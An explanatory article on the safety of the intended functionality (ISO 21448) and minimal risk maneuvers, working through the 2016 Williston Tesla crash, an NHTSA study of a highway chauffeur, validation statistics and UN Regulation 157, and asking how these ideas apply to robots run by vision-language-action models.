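# Safety of the Intended Functionality and Minimal Risk Maneuvers as Models for Embodied AI

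## Why a machine with no broken part can still be dangerous

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the branch of safety engineering that deals with hazards from machines in which nothing has broken. It comes from the car industry, where driver assistance and self-driving systems depend on cameras, radar and learned software. If a car's camera fails, a simple electronic check detects that no new frames are arriving. But a working camera can deliver a sharp picture of a white truck across the road, and the car will still drive on if the software classifies the truck as bright sky.

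The second case is close to Tesla's account of a crash near Williston, Florida, on May 7, 2016. A Model S running Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, struck the side of a trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it, killing the driver. According to Tesla's statement, quoted in The Daily Beast's *driver killed in self driving car crash* (2016), neither Autopilot nor the driver detected the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) ruled out mechanical failure in either vehicle in its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

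### Functional safety, and what it cannot detect

An older discipline, functional safety, covers failures such as a dead camera. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The version for cars is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011 and revised in 2018.

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 first list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause, then rate each event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the injury could happen. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it would be for a driver to prevent the injury. Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. An event rated S3, E4 and C3 gets ASIL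 D, and each step down on any scale lowers the level by one. Suppose a lane-keeping camera fails on a highway, where a crash could be fatal (S3) and the car often drives (E4). If an alert driver can easily take the wheel, controllability is C1 and the event gets ASIL B. Without a driver, controllability is C3 and the same failure gets ASIL D.

The level determines how rigorously the engineers must guard against the event. They trace how a fault (an abnormal condition in a part) leads to an error (a wrong value in the system) and then to a failure (the function stops doing its job), and they add monitors to interrupt this chain. For example, a timer detects a missing frame, a checksum detects corrupted data, and a second processor repeats a calculation to check the result. When a monitor detects a problem, the system enters a safe state, one that poses no unreasonable risk. Lane-keeping can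 simply switch off and warn the driver, who is still there to steer.

Each of these monitors needs a reference to compare against. When the car misreads the truck, every comparison passes. The frames arrive on time, the checksums match, and a second processor running the same software on the same picture reaches the same wrong answer. To detect the error, the car would have to compare that answer with the actual road, but it has no independent record of the road. A different kind of sensor can help, though it also has limits.

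ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe, and it covers only faults that make the system deviate from that function. ISO (2022) acknowledges in ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, that someone could consider misreading a truck a design fault that belongs under functional safety. But ISO 26262 does not cover a car that hits a truck while following its design exactly, because the car has not deviated from its intended function.

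### Functional insufficiencies

When a system behaves dangerously with no broken part, ISO calls the cause a functional insufficiency, and it distinguishes two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a wrong or incomplete account of what the system should do. One of ISO's examples is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the equipment or software can do, such as a sensor's short range or a lack of computing power. Either kind can be present in a car for years without consequence until a triggering condition, some feature of the situation such as low sun or an odd object, leads to hazardous behavior.

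The Williston crash involved both limits of performance and a gap in the specification, although it happened before ISO introduced its terms for them. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a defect investigation covering about 44,000 Teslas. It closed the case without identifying a defect, or any incident in which the systems had not performed as designed. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains how that was possible. The camera's software classified objects using a large set of images of the rear ends of vehicles, so the side of a trailer was not a true target for it. The radar's designers had built it to detect vehicles moving along the same line as the car. Automatic braking required the two sensors to agree. Those were limits of performance. The specification also had a gap. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers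 and several major suppliers, and none said that their automatic braking systems of that generation were meant to brake for crossing traffic.

These findings make Tesla's explanation seem incomplete. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness told the NTSB that glare was not a problem. The board concluded that the car's control system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path, so a dark trailer might well have gone undetected too.

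A research project sponsored by NHTSA reported in 2011 that automatic braking could not respond reliably to crossing vehicles, and that attempts to make it do so had to be weighed against more unnecessary braking. Tesla and its competitors left this gap open because they designed their classifiers to avoid such false alarms. ISO illustrates the triggering condition with the opposite mistake, in which an emergency braking system takes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. Making the detector more sensitive reduces the risk of missing a vehicle but increases the risk of unnecessary braking, and no part is broken in either case.

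A simpler remedy is to restrict where the system may run. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a system's makers designed it for, such as certain road types, speeds, weather and lighting. Trucks do not turn across the lanes of a highway that traffic can enter only by ramps, so a system that cannot detect crossing vehicles is much less dangerous there. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, only on such highways. The car did not enforce this instruction, and Autopilot ran on US-27A, where the crash happened, even though that road had ordinary junctions.

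The car driver's role in the crash also falls within SOTIF. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage for long periods. ISO 21448 covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, and NHTSA judged distractions of more than seven seconds to be uncommon but foreseeable.

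### Stopping when nobody can take over

The fallback is whatever a system or its user does when the normal function cannot safely continue. Who provides it depends on the level of driving automation, on a scale from 0 to 5. The driver provides it up to Level 2, which was Autopilot's level. At Level 3, a person has to be ready to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the system provides the fallback itself, since there may be nobody at the wheel or even in the car.

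The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a car in that position should reach, and the minimal risk maneuver is the movement that takes it there from normal driving. The car might slow down, change lanes, pull onto the shoulder and stop with its hazard lights on. A lane-keeping system could simply switch off because a driver was there to steer, but a driverless car that switched off while moving would have no one steering it. It has to keep perceiving, steering and braking until it has stopped, possibly with the same equipment that caused the problem.

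ISO treats the minimal risk condition as the counterpart of functional safety's safe state, but defines it more weakly, as a state that reduces risk when the car cannot complete its trip. The remaining risk can still be high, as when a car stops in the middle lane of a dark motorway rather than on a wide shoulder.

The Tesla in the Williston crash had an early form of this fallback. If the driver's hands stayed off the wheel, the car gave escalating warnings for about half a minute, then slowed to a stop in its lane and turned on its hazard lights. It was not designed to find a better place to stop.

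The fallback's trigger was a larger limitation. It responded to the driver's hands being off the wheel, so an undetected truck could not set it off. Above 45 mph, the first warning on that car came after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel, but the NTSB calculated that the two drivers had at most 10.4 seconds in which to see each other. Any fallback can begin only after something has detected a problem, such as ice on a sensor or a road outside the ODD. It therefore cannot protect against a confident misreading like the one at Williston, which the system does not recognize as an error.

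### Robots that run on one learned model

Both ideas developed around cars, which are one example of embodied AI. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from an automotive engineering congress, defines embodied AI as AI that perceives, decides and acts through a physical device. This also includes warehouse robots, factory arms and drones. More and more of these machines run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into motion.

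Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, set out the usual form. At each time step $t$ the model receives one or more camera images and, in many systems, readings of the robot's own joints and gripper. It also has an instruction $l$, such as a request to put a red block in a bowl. It produces an action $a_t$, a set of numbers that might specify how far the hand should move or how much torque each joint should apply. Mathematically the model is a probability distribution over actions,

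$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l),$$

where $o_{\le t}$ stands for the observations up to that moment and $\theta$ for the network's learned weights. Many models produce a "chunk" of several future actions from a single observation. The motion is smoother that way, but the robot replans less often, and late in a chunk it is acting on an old picture.

The network has three parts. A visual encoder converts the images into numerical features, a large language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into motor commands. Developers usually start with components already trained on images and text from the internet. They then train the model on recorded demonstrations, many of them by people operating robots remotely, and adjust $\theta$ to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. One widely used collection, Open X-Embodiment, has about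 a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. Nobody has to write down what the robot should do near a hot stove. The demonstrations largely take the place of a specification, and it is hard to check a million of them for what is missing.

Conventional self-driving cars and robots use a pipeline of separate modules: perception produces a list of objects and their positions, planning chooses a path around them, and control turns the path into steering and braking. After a crash with a truck, an investigator can check whether the truck was on the list. A VLA model that goes straight from images to actions need not contain such a list. The congress white paper acknowledges that end-to-end designs demand more validation and testing after development because they are harder to interpret.

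Some VLA models produce intermediate results that a person can inspect. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build and train them, a model can write out its next subtask in words, or predict future observations to serve as subgoals, as the current system π0.7 does. These outputs help only if the robot acts on them. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that a robot may generate a sensible plan and carry out actions that contradict it.

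The technology is moving quickly. In July 2026, Google DeepMind presented a model that controls a robot's whole body (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). Its successor followed on November 10, and Parada describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

A household robot gets a new task with every request, unlike a highway driving system, which has only one. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a robot to clean the kitchen and assumes it will not mix bleach and ammonia. Their other examples include not leaving plastic on a stove and not handing an uncut blueberry to an infant. Collision avoidance and force limits, the traditional concerns of robot safety, do not cover these cases, because the danger depends on what the objects are and what is likely to happen to them next.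 Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such constraints.

A robot that mixes the two cleaners has working cameras and motors, and it is doing roughly what the user asked. This is at least as clear a case of functional insufficiency as the white truck. The other concepts fit robots less well. Defining an ODD requires stating in advance the conditions in which the machine will work. A minimal risk maneuver works only if the machine is less dangerous once it has stopped, but a robot that halts after pouring the ammonia leaves the fumes in the room. ISO wrote its standard only for series-production road vehicles, and it is unclear whether two ideas built for cars can guide robots that take open-ended instructions.

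## ISO 21448, worked through on a highway driving system

A study for NHTSA provides a detailed public example of how ISO 21448 works on a car. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied the SOTIF process to a "highway chauffeur", a Level 3 system that drives by itself on highways and asks the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. The system is a generic design that no company sells, and they analyzed it on paper, without simulation or road tests.

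### History and scope

ISO published its first SOTIF guidance in 2019 as a Publicly Available Specification, a kind of provisional standard. It covered only Levels 1 and 2, at which the driver still watches the road. Becker and colleagues used this version, so they had to extend it to a system whose driver may look away. The full standard, published in June 2022, covers every level of driving automation, reworks the definitions and adds a clause on monitoring vehicles after customers start using them.

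A second edition of ISO 21448 is at an early stage. The study of a working draft began on July 3, 2026, according to ISO's project page, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The scope on that page is the same as the 2022 edition's, so as of July 2026 there was no sign that the standard would extend beyond road vehicles.

The standard covers systems that need a correct picture of their surroundings and build it with complex sensors and software. These include emergency braking and automated driving at any level, including the work of a remote operator who can affect the car's decisions. The standard excludes airbags because engineers already have well-established ways of testing them.

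Several kinds of danger fall outside ISO 21448. ISO 26262 covers broken parts, and a cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks on the car's software. ISO 21448 also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which it calls feature abuse. Foreseeable misuse remains in scope, so the distinction between misuse and abuse matters. A driver who falls asleep while using a Level 2 system is misusing it. The industry experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed classified attaching an object to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands as abuse.

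### From a triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 describes harm as the result of a chain of causes. A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, which makes the vehicle behave hazardously. If this happens in a situation where someone could get hurt, it is a hazardous event. Harm follows if nobody brings the event under control.

One case that Becker and colleagues describe shows each step. Where lane markings are missing, a highway chauffeur may keep its position by following the car ahead. If that car swerves (the triggering condition), the chauffeur's software treats that car's path as the lane (the functional insufficiency) and steers out of the real lane (the hazardous behavior). On an empty road this may cause no harm. With another vehicle alongside, it becomes a hazardous event, and the two may collide unless a driver reacts in time.

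A weakness in one component does not always affect the vehicle's behavior. ISO 21448 calls a weakness a single-point insufficiency if it can cause hazardous behavior by itself, and a multiple-point insufficiency if it can do so only in combination with others. The Tesla at Williston braked automatically only when camera and radar agreed, so a miss by either sensor was enough to prevent automatic braking. If the car had braked whenever either sensor detected something, automatic braking would have failed only if both had missed the trailer.

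Misuse can contribute to harm in two ways. In what ISO calls direct misuse, the driver helps trigger the hazardous behavior, for example by switching on a highway system in a city, where it does not respond to a stop sign. Indirect misuse, such as falling asleep at Level 2, does not make the car behave any worse, but it means the driver can no longer correct it. In ISO's example, harm occurs only if one triggering condition makes the car follow a wrong path, the driver is inattentive, and a second triggering condition makes the driver-monitoring camera miss the inattention.

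### Known and unknown scenarios

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, depending on whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behavior.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the system handles the scenario safely, such as clear lane markings in good weather | Area 2: the developer knows that the system cannot handle the scenario safely, such as a swerving car ahead where markings are missing |
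| **Unknown** | Area 4: the system would handle the scenario safely, though nobody has considered it | Area 3: the system would behave hazardously, and nobody has found this out yet |

The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3. When a test driver or analyst discovers a new hazardous scenario, it moves from Area 3 to Area 2. Once engineers change the design and show that the change works, the scenario moves to Area 1. They do not search for Area 4 scenarios, since these need no correction.

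A developer can count the scenarios in Area 2 but not those in Area 3. After ten new discoveries in a month, there could be few left to find or many. The experts in the highway study agreed that developers are unlikely ever to find every scenario in Area 3, so the remaining ones are part of the risk developers accept when they release the car.

### Specifying the system and its hazards

The process starts by describing what the system should do and what it consists of. Becker and colleagues specified a car that drives itself at up to 80 mph on divided highways with clear lane markings. It keeps to the center of its lane and changes lanes to overtake, but it does not handle ramps or junctions. The car observes the road with cameras and radar, and it uses GPS and maps to determine which road it is on. Standard GPS is accurate only to within 2 to 5 meters, which is too coarse to keep a car centered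 in its lane.

The choice of sensors matters for SOTIF from the start, because heavy glare affects a camera and a film of water affects a radar. ISO 26262 does not require developers to name the sensors at this stage. They can work out the effects of a steering failure before choosing a camera.

Under the specification, when the chauffeur reaches its limits, it gives the driver increasingly urgent alerts while it keeps driving. Becker and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 to 15 seconds for a driver to take over. At 80 mph, the car covers about 360 to 540 meters in that time, in conditions the chauffeur has already detected as too difficult. If the driver does not respond, the chauffeur may stop the car in the emergency lane.

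The developer then identifies hazards. Becker and colleagues used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method in which engineers go through each command that a controller can give and ask when giving it, or not giving it, would be dangerous. The chauffeur can adjust its position in the lane, change lanes or ask the driver to take over. The engineers also examined what the driver might do with the steering wheel, the pedals and the on/off control. They arrived at four hazards:

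- The car leaves its lane or the road.
- The car changes lanes into a space that is not free.
- The car does not complete a lane change and stays between two lanes.
- The system interferes with a higher-priority safety system, such as automatic emergency braking.

The analysis combined each hazard with the types of road on which the car might be driving. For example, leaving the lane could lead to a sideswipe on a multi-lane highway, or to a head-on crash in a reversible lane, where the direction of traffic changes.

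The risk rating is simpler than in functional safety and assigns no ASIL. A hazardous event stays in the analysis if it could injure someone and is not easy to control. Since a Level 3 driver may be looking elsewhere, Becker and colleagues assumed that nobody would intervene in time, so every event stayed in. They concluded that developers need more guidance on rating controllability when the driver is not watching the road.

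The hazards hardly differ between the two standards. In an earlier study, members of the same team applied ISO 26262 to a lane-centering system and found the first and fourth hazards on the list. That system did not change lanes, so the other two could not arise. The earlier study also identified a sudden loss of lane centering, which the team left out of the SOTIF analysis because it results from an electronic failure.

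### Deciding how much risk may remain

Before testing, the developer sets acceptance criteria, which are the levels of remaining risk it will argue are tolerable. A criterion can be a number derived from traffic statistics, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometer, or a comparison with a familiar risk. For example, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, a disturbance of similar size that drivers can handle.

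For developers without good statistics, the 2019 text described two general principles. One, known by its French acronym GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The other requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so a developer keeps reducing it until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Becker and colleagues point out that under GAMAB one hazard could become much worse if the others improved by more, and that under ALARP a developer could release a dangerous system because no affordable remedy exists. They suggest adding a fixed limit on risk to both principles.

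Human drivers provide another benchmark. On US highways, light vehicles have about 43 lane-change crashes per billion miles, according to the study's figures. The comparison is rough because the crash data do not separate highways with ramps from other major roads, and they leave out minor crashes that nobody reported to the police.

### Searching for triggers and changing the design

Engineers search for triggering conditions both by asking what could expose each component's known limits and by asking how road conditions and driver behavior could affect the system. To prompt ideas, Becker and colleagues compiled 210 scenario variables, many of them from the codes that US investigators use to record fatal crashes. These include crosswinds, swaying trailers and pedestrians in dark clothing.

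The search produced 81 triggering conditions ("triggering events" in the 2019 text). Fifty-nine concern the technology. For example, a camera may fail to detect black ice, lane software may mistake skid marks for lane lines, and tracking software may detect the cab of a truck but not its flatbed trailer. The other 22 concern the driver and the controls. For example, the driver might be asleep, or the system might hand over control at the end of a countdown even if the driver is not paying attention.

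Many of the 59 would not count as triggering conditions under the 2022 definitions. Software that misses a flatbed trailer has a functional insufficiency, and the triggering condition is the arrival of such a trailer. Keeping the two apart is useful because an engineer who has identified the weakness can then look for other vehicles that might expose it.

The 2019 text gives no clear rule for how specific the list should be. "Low-contrast lane markings" is a single entry in the study, but it covers raised dots used instead of paint, short markings in a construction zone, and lines that are hard to see where asphalt changes to concrete. Conditions also combine, and there are about 1.5 million ways to choose three of the 210 variables. Many of these combinations are impossible or harmless, but the rest are still too many to examine by hand. Becker and colleagues consider it unlikely that any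 analysis would capture every triggering condition.

Three of the 126 proposed countermeasures restrict where the system may run, for example by keeping it out of reversible lanes that have no adequate barrier against oncoming traffic. Drivers may not know what counts as an adequate barrier, so the car has to use its maps and sensors to determine whether a lane has one.

Another 107 countermeasures improve the design. When the chauffeur follows another car, it could check that car's path against roadside landmarks to avoid copying a swerve. A camera cannot reliably detect black ice, but the chauffeur could compare its planned path with its actual path and ask the driver to take over if the two diverge. The remaining 16 concern takeover and misuse. One is a training program on the car's screen that the driver must complete before using the system on the road.

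Many of the design improvements rely on a confidence threshold. In one illustration, the car starts to hand over control if the software's confidence in its result stays below 98% for more than a second. This does not help when the software mistakes a skid mark for a lane line with 99% confidence. The study also leaves most of the thresholds blank, because they depend on the system.

A countermeasure for functional safety can create a SOTIF problem. An electronic failure could command maximum steering torque, so engineers may limit the torque to a level that a driver can overpower. But this also limits how sharp a bend the system can follow, and any sharper bend becomes a triggering condition. This is one reason engineers update the specification after every change and look again for hazards and triggering conditions.

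### Testing known scenarios, then unknown ones

The developer then draws up a test strategy, starting with the known hazardous scenarios. Engineers test the sensors, planning software and actuators separately before testing the whole car, using simulation, test tracks and public roads. They also vary each scenario, for instance by changing the amount of rain. The safety researchers Koopman and Wagner, whom Becker and colleagues cite, recommend concentrating on the harder variations instead of the typical ones.

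A car can pass a lane-keeping test by luck. On a road with leftover markings from construction work, one system may recognize the correct line, while another has low confidence in every line and happens to follow the right one. Both cars stay in their lane, so testers need the software's internal confidence values as well as the car's path to tell the two systems apart.

Developers cannot write a list of tests for unknown scenarios, so they drive on public roads, feed randomized inputs into simulations and collect data from fleets. These methods can support each other. If a test driver encounters a difficult combination of light and weather, engineers can reproduce it in simulation and add a car that cuts in, without waiting for the two to occur together on the road.

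Koopman and Wagner also distinguish driving to find new hazardous scenarios from driving to demonstrate that a finished system is safe. If a developer keeps finding such scenarios during the demonstration, it ended the search too early or has a problem elsewhere in its validation.

### How many hours are enough

A validation target is the test result that would show an acceptance criterion is met. ISO's example is an endurance run of a certain number of hours without hazardous behavior. The 2019 text recommends that developers choose and justify a length of testing, and the experts in the highway study generally saw this as a gap.

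The required length can be estimated with basic statistics. Suppose that dangerous events happen at random, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of having none in $T$ hours is

$$P(\text{no events in } T) = e^{-\lambda T}.$$

After a test without any events, a high rate is implausible but not impossible. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean test would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

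$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

The developer therefore needs about 3 million hours without an event to show with 95% confidence that events occur less than once per million hours. A hundred cars driving day and night would take almost three and a half years to log those hours. By the same rule, matching the figure of 43 lane-change crashes per billion miles would take about 70 million miles without such a crash.

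Even a good system can fail this test. A system with a true rate of exactly one event per million hours has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million hours without an event, and one that is ten times safer has a chance of $e^{-0.3}$, or about 74%. A single event raises the upper bound to about $4.7/T$, so the developer would need 4.7 million hours in total. Becker and colleagues add that the developer may have to restart the count after a design change, because the change could introduce new hazards. The calculation also assumes that the test roads and weather resemble those that customers will encounter.

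A developer can reduce the mileage by measuring something that happens more often than crashes. For Level 3 systems, Becker and colleagues propose the condition

$$F \ge P_1\,[\,P_2 P_3 + (1 - P_2)\,P_4\,].$$

Here $F$ is the acceptable risk. $P_1$ is the probability of encountering a triggering condition that requires the driver to take over, and $P_2$ is the probability that the system fails to detect that anything is wrong. $P_3$ is the probability that a driver who gets no alert fails to prevent the consequences, and $P_4$ is the same probability for a driver who gets one.

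Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system fails to notice 1% of these situations, and that drivers fail in 90% of cases without an alert and 0.1% of cases with one. The expression in brackets is then about 0.01. If every such failure led to a crash, the car could encounter triggering conditions a hundred times as often as it may crash. The developer could demonstrate that rate with about 700,000 miles of driving instead of 70 million.

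The developer would still have to measure the other three probabilities. Becker and colleagues note that these data are not readily available and that the formula treats the probabilities as independent, though they may not be. In the invented example, 90% of the risk comes from the 1% of situations that the system does not detect. These situations are especially hard to count because the car gives no alert when they occur.

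### Release and operation

After testing, the developer evaluates whether the remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios meets the acceptance criteria, and recommends for or against release. After release, the developer has to watch for new problems, assess them and resolve them. ISO added this last step in 2022, so the highway study does not include it.

Monitoring can produce evidence much faster than testing. If 10,000 customers each use the system for an hour a day, they accumulate 3 million hours in 300 days. But during that time, they and others on the road are exposed to any hazards the developer failed to find.

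### Criticisms and replies

Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, examined 51 papers from 2018 to 2023. The main challenges they identified in applying the standard include unknown scenarios, human factors, sensor limits and system complexity. They also found that researchers have paid too little attention to human factors, a notable gap because more than a quarter of the triggering conditions in the highway study involved the driver or the controls.

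One way to address unknown scenarios is to generate them by computer. Some of the methods in the review use genetic algorithms, which repeatedly select and recombine the most dangerous simulated scenarios to find worse ones. Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, start from real traffic instead. In a proposal made for road approval in Singapore and based on an early draft of the SOTIF standard, they propose recording ordinary driving and breaking it down into events such as lane changes. They then estimate how often each speed or distance occurs and generate new variations, choosing more of the rare and dangerous ones.

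Engineers can find dangerous cases with far less driving by varying recorded events in simulation and running the dangerous versions more often than they occur on the road. To turn the results into a crash rate, they have to correct for this oversampling. If they simulate a very close cut-in 1,000 times as often as it happens, each resulting crash should count as a thousandth of a crash. The correction requires good estimates of how rare the event is, but rare events have the least data. Varying the distances and speeds in recorded events also cannot produce a kind of event that never appears in the recordings, such as a mattress falling off a truck.

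Another approach is for the car to recognize unfamiliar situations while driving. The review covers work by Henriksson and colleagues in which software detects input that differs from its training data, which can trigger a fallback. Patel and colleagues note that the detection threshold needs precise tuning. If it is too sensitive, the car will keep handing control back on ordinary roads, and if it is too lax, the car will miss situations that need a fallback.

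Critics also doubt that the analysis can ever be complete. Poddey and colleagues, also covered in the review, argue that functional safety and SOTIF together address only part of the risk in a complex system. Some researchers rely on a detailed database of accidents in Germany, so their findings may not hold in other countries.

The quantitative risk norm, a method that Patel and colleagues describe, avoids the need to list every situation. The developer sets a maximum frequency for each level of harm and derives safety goals from types of incident. But the developer still has to show that the frequencies are low enough, which for severe injuries again requires millions of hours of testing. Someone also has to decide how many incidents of each kind are acceptable, which the reviewers recognize as an ethical question.

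Other researchers try to calculate the risk from its parts. A Bayesian network, for example, combines the probability of fog with the probability that a camera misses a vehicle in fog, and so on up to the probability of a crash. The result depends on these input probabilities, which experts have to estimate where data are missing. Several of these methods have had little practical testing. Putze and colleagues demonstrated theirs on a simplified model of a lane-keeping system, and the reviewers caution that it may not apply directly to other systems.

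Patel and colleagues found no unified criteria for judging whether SOTIF measures work, and call on researchers to establish some. Without such criteria, two manufacturers could both follow ISO 21448 on similar highway systems, choose different acceptance criteria and test lengths, and release cars with quite different levels of remaining risk.

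## What the rules require of a minimal risk maneuver

ISO 21448 leaves developers to choose and defend their own level of acceptable risk. Other standards and laws govern what a car does when it can no longer drive safely, and some set exact times and braking limits. They differ on what a minimal risk condition is and who may end it.

### How low the risk has to be

The best-known definition of a minimal risk condition is in J3016, the standard on levels of driving automation from the engineering association SAE International. J3016 defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition requires only that stopping is less dangerous than driving on. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British national standards body BSI, uses similar wording but adds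 "or other loss", which extends the definition to harm other than collisions.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem et al., 2026) compares SAE's definition with two others. ISO/TR 4804, a technical report from 2020, defines the maneuver as the system's capability to move the vehicle between nominal and minimal risk conditions, without setting a level of risk. The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has the strongest wording, defining the maneuver as one "aimed at minimizing risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition". Even this definition does not guarantee the lowest possible risk, because a maneuver can fail to achieve its aim.

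*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) describes the minimal risk condition as the state with the least risk in the current situation, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "minimal". But the least risky state the car can reach at that moment may still be dangerous.

For this reason, Stolte and colleagues distinguish the minimal risk condition from the safe state, and Brettin and colleagues adopt their terms. A stopped car whose risk is above the accepted threshold is in a minimal risk condition but not in a safe state. The EU definition treats the two as the same. In a safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), a developer who has shown that the car always reaches a minimal risk condition still has to show that the risk there is acceptable.

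Gyllenhammar and colleagues, whom Kröger and Brettin cite, propose judging this by how often the car performs the maneuver, how risky its stopping position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation. As a rough formula, the added risk per hour of driving is

$$R \approx f\,(m + r\,t),$$

where $f$ is the number of maneuvers per hour, $m$ is the risk during each maneuver, $r$ is the risk per minute of standing still and $t$ is the number of minutes until the car leaves. If a traffic lane is thirty times as dangerous per minute as the shoulder, two minutes in the lane add as much risk as an hour on the shoulder. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by recovering cars faster or by making fewer stops, as well as by choosing better places to stop.

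### What sets off the maneuver

Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk maneuver in a privately owned car. They sorted them into three groups, without claiming that the list is complete:

- **Failures within the ODD.** These include a crash, a power failure, a software error and a lost radio connection, as well as local fog, flash ice and objects on the road.
- **Reaching the limits of the ODD.** For example, the car leaves its ODD and the driver does not take over, or the sensors no longer provide reliable information.
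- **Events that the design did not consider.** These include hazards that the designers could have foreseen but overlooked, conditions more extreme than they assumed, and passengers who behave incorrectly.

The first group mixes faults, which ISO 26262 covers, with triggering conditions, which ISO 21448 covers. The two require different stops. A failed steering motor may prevent the car from reaching the shoulder. In fog, the steering still works, but drivers behind may not see the stopped car in time.

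The third group is the hardest to act on, because a car has no monitor designed for a hazard that nobody considered.

The most detailed rules on triggers are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These Level 3 systems drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation requires the system to recognize all situations in which it has to return control to the driver. No developer could prove that a system does this in the unknown hazardous scenarios that ISO 21448 calls Area 3. In practice, the manufacturer declares the types of situation in which the car will request a takeover, and a testing body assesses them.

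For an event known in advance, such as a highway exit, the car has to request a takeover early enough to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. For roadwork, bad weather or missing lane markings, it has to request one as soon as it detects the problem. It must also do so if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

A driver can also be in the seat but unable to take over. The system checks for signs of availability, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has detected fewer than two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver. If the warning has no effect within 15 seconds, the car requests a takeover.

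### Ten seconds, then a gentle stop

The request consists of a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and it must intensify within 4 seconds. Meanwhile the car keeps driving. It may slow down but generally may not stop unless the traffic situation requires it. If the driver does not respond, the minimal risk maneuver may begin no earlier than 10 seconds after the request started. After a severe failure of the car or the system, the maneuver may begin immediately.

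During the maneuver, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s², about 40% of the acceleration due to gravity. It may brake harder after a severe failure, or very briefly as a jolt to get the driver's attention. For constant braking at a rate $a$ from a speed $v$, the stopping time and distance are

$$t = \frac{v}{a}, \qquad d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With the 10-second wait at constant speed included, the figures are:

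| | From 60 km/h | From 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the 10-second wait | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking time at 4 m/s² | 4 s | 9 s |
| Braking distance at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total distance | about 200 m | about 520 m |

A car approaching its exit at 130 km/h must therefore make the request at least half a kilometer before it. If the car brakes more gently, at 2 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 326 m.

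At 130 km/h, the car would reach a blockage 200 m ahead in less than 6 seconds, which is too soon for this procedure. The regulation separately requires the car to stop for a blocked lane, and to perform an "emergency manoeuvre" if a collision is imminent. Any braking above 5.0 m/s² counts as an emergency maneuver, during which the car may brake as hard as it can. The system continues to operate after an emergency maneuver but switches off after a minimal risk maneuver.

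These figures come from the version of Regulation 157 in force since January 2023. The Council of the EU listed the regulation among those that UN regulators could amend in June 2026, so a later version may differ.

### Where the car stops

The ISO 23793 series distinguishes three kinds of stop. In a straight stop, the car brakes without steering to follow the lane. In an in-lane stop, it steers to stay between the lane markings as it brakes. In a road shoulder stop, it leaves the traffic lanes, so it also has to check for vehicles beside and behind it. Part 1, published in 2024, covers the first two. Part 2, on shoulder stops, is still a draft.

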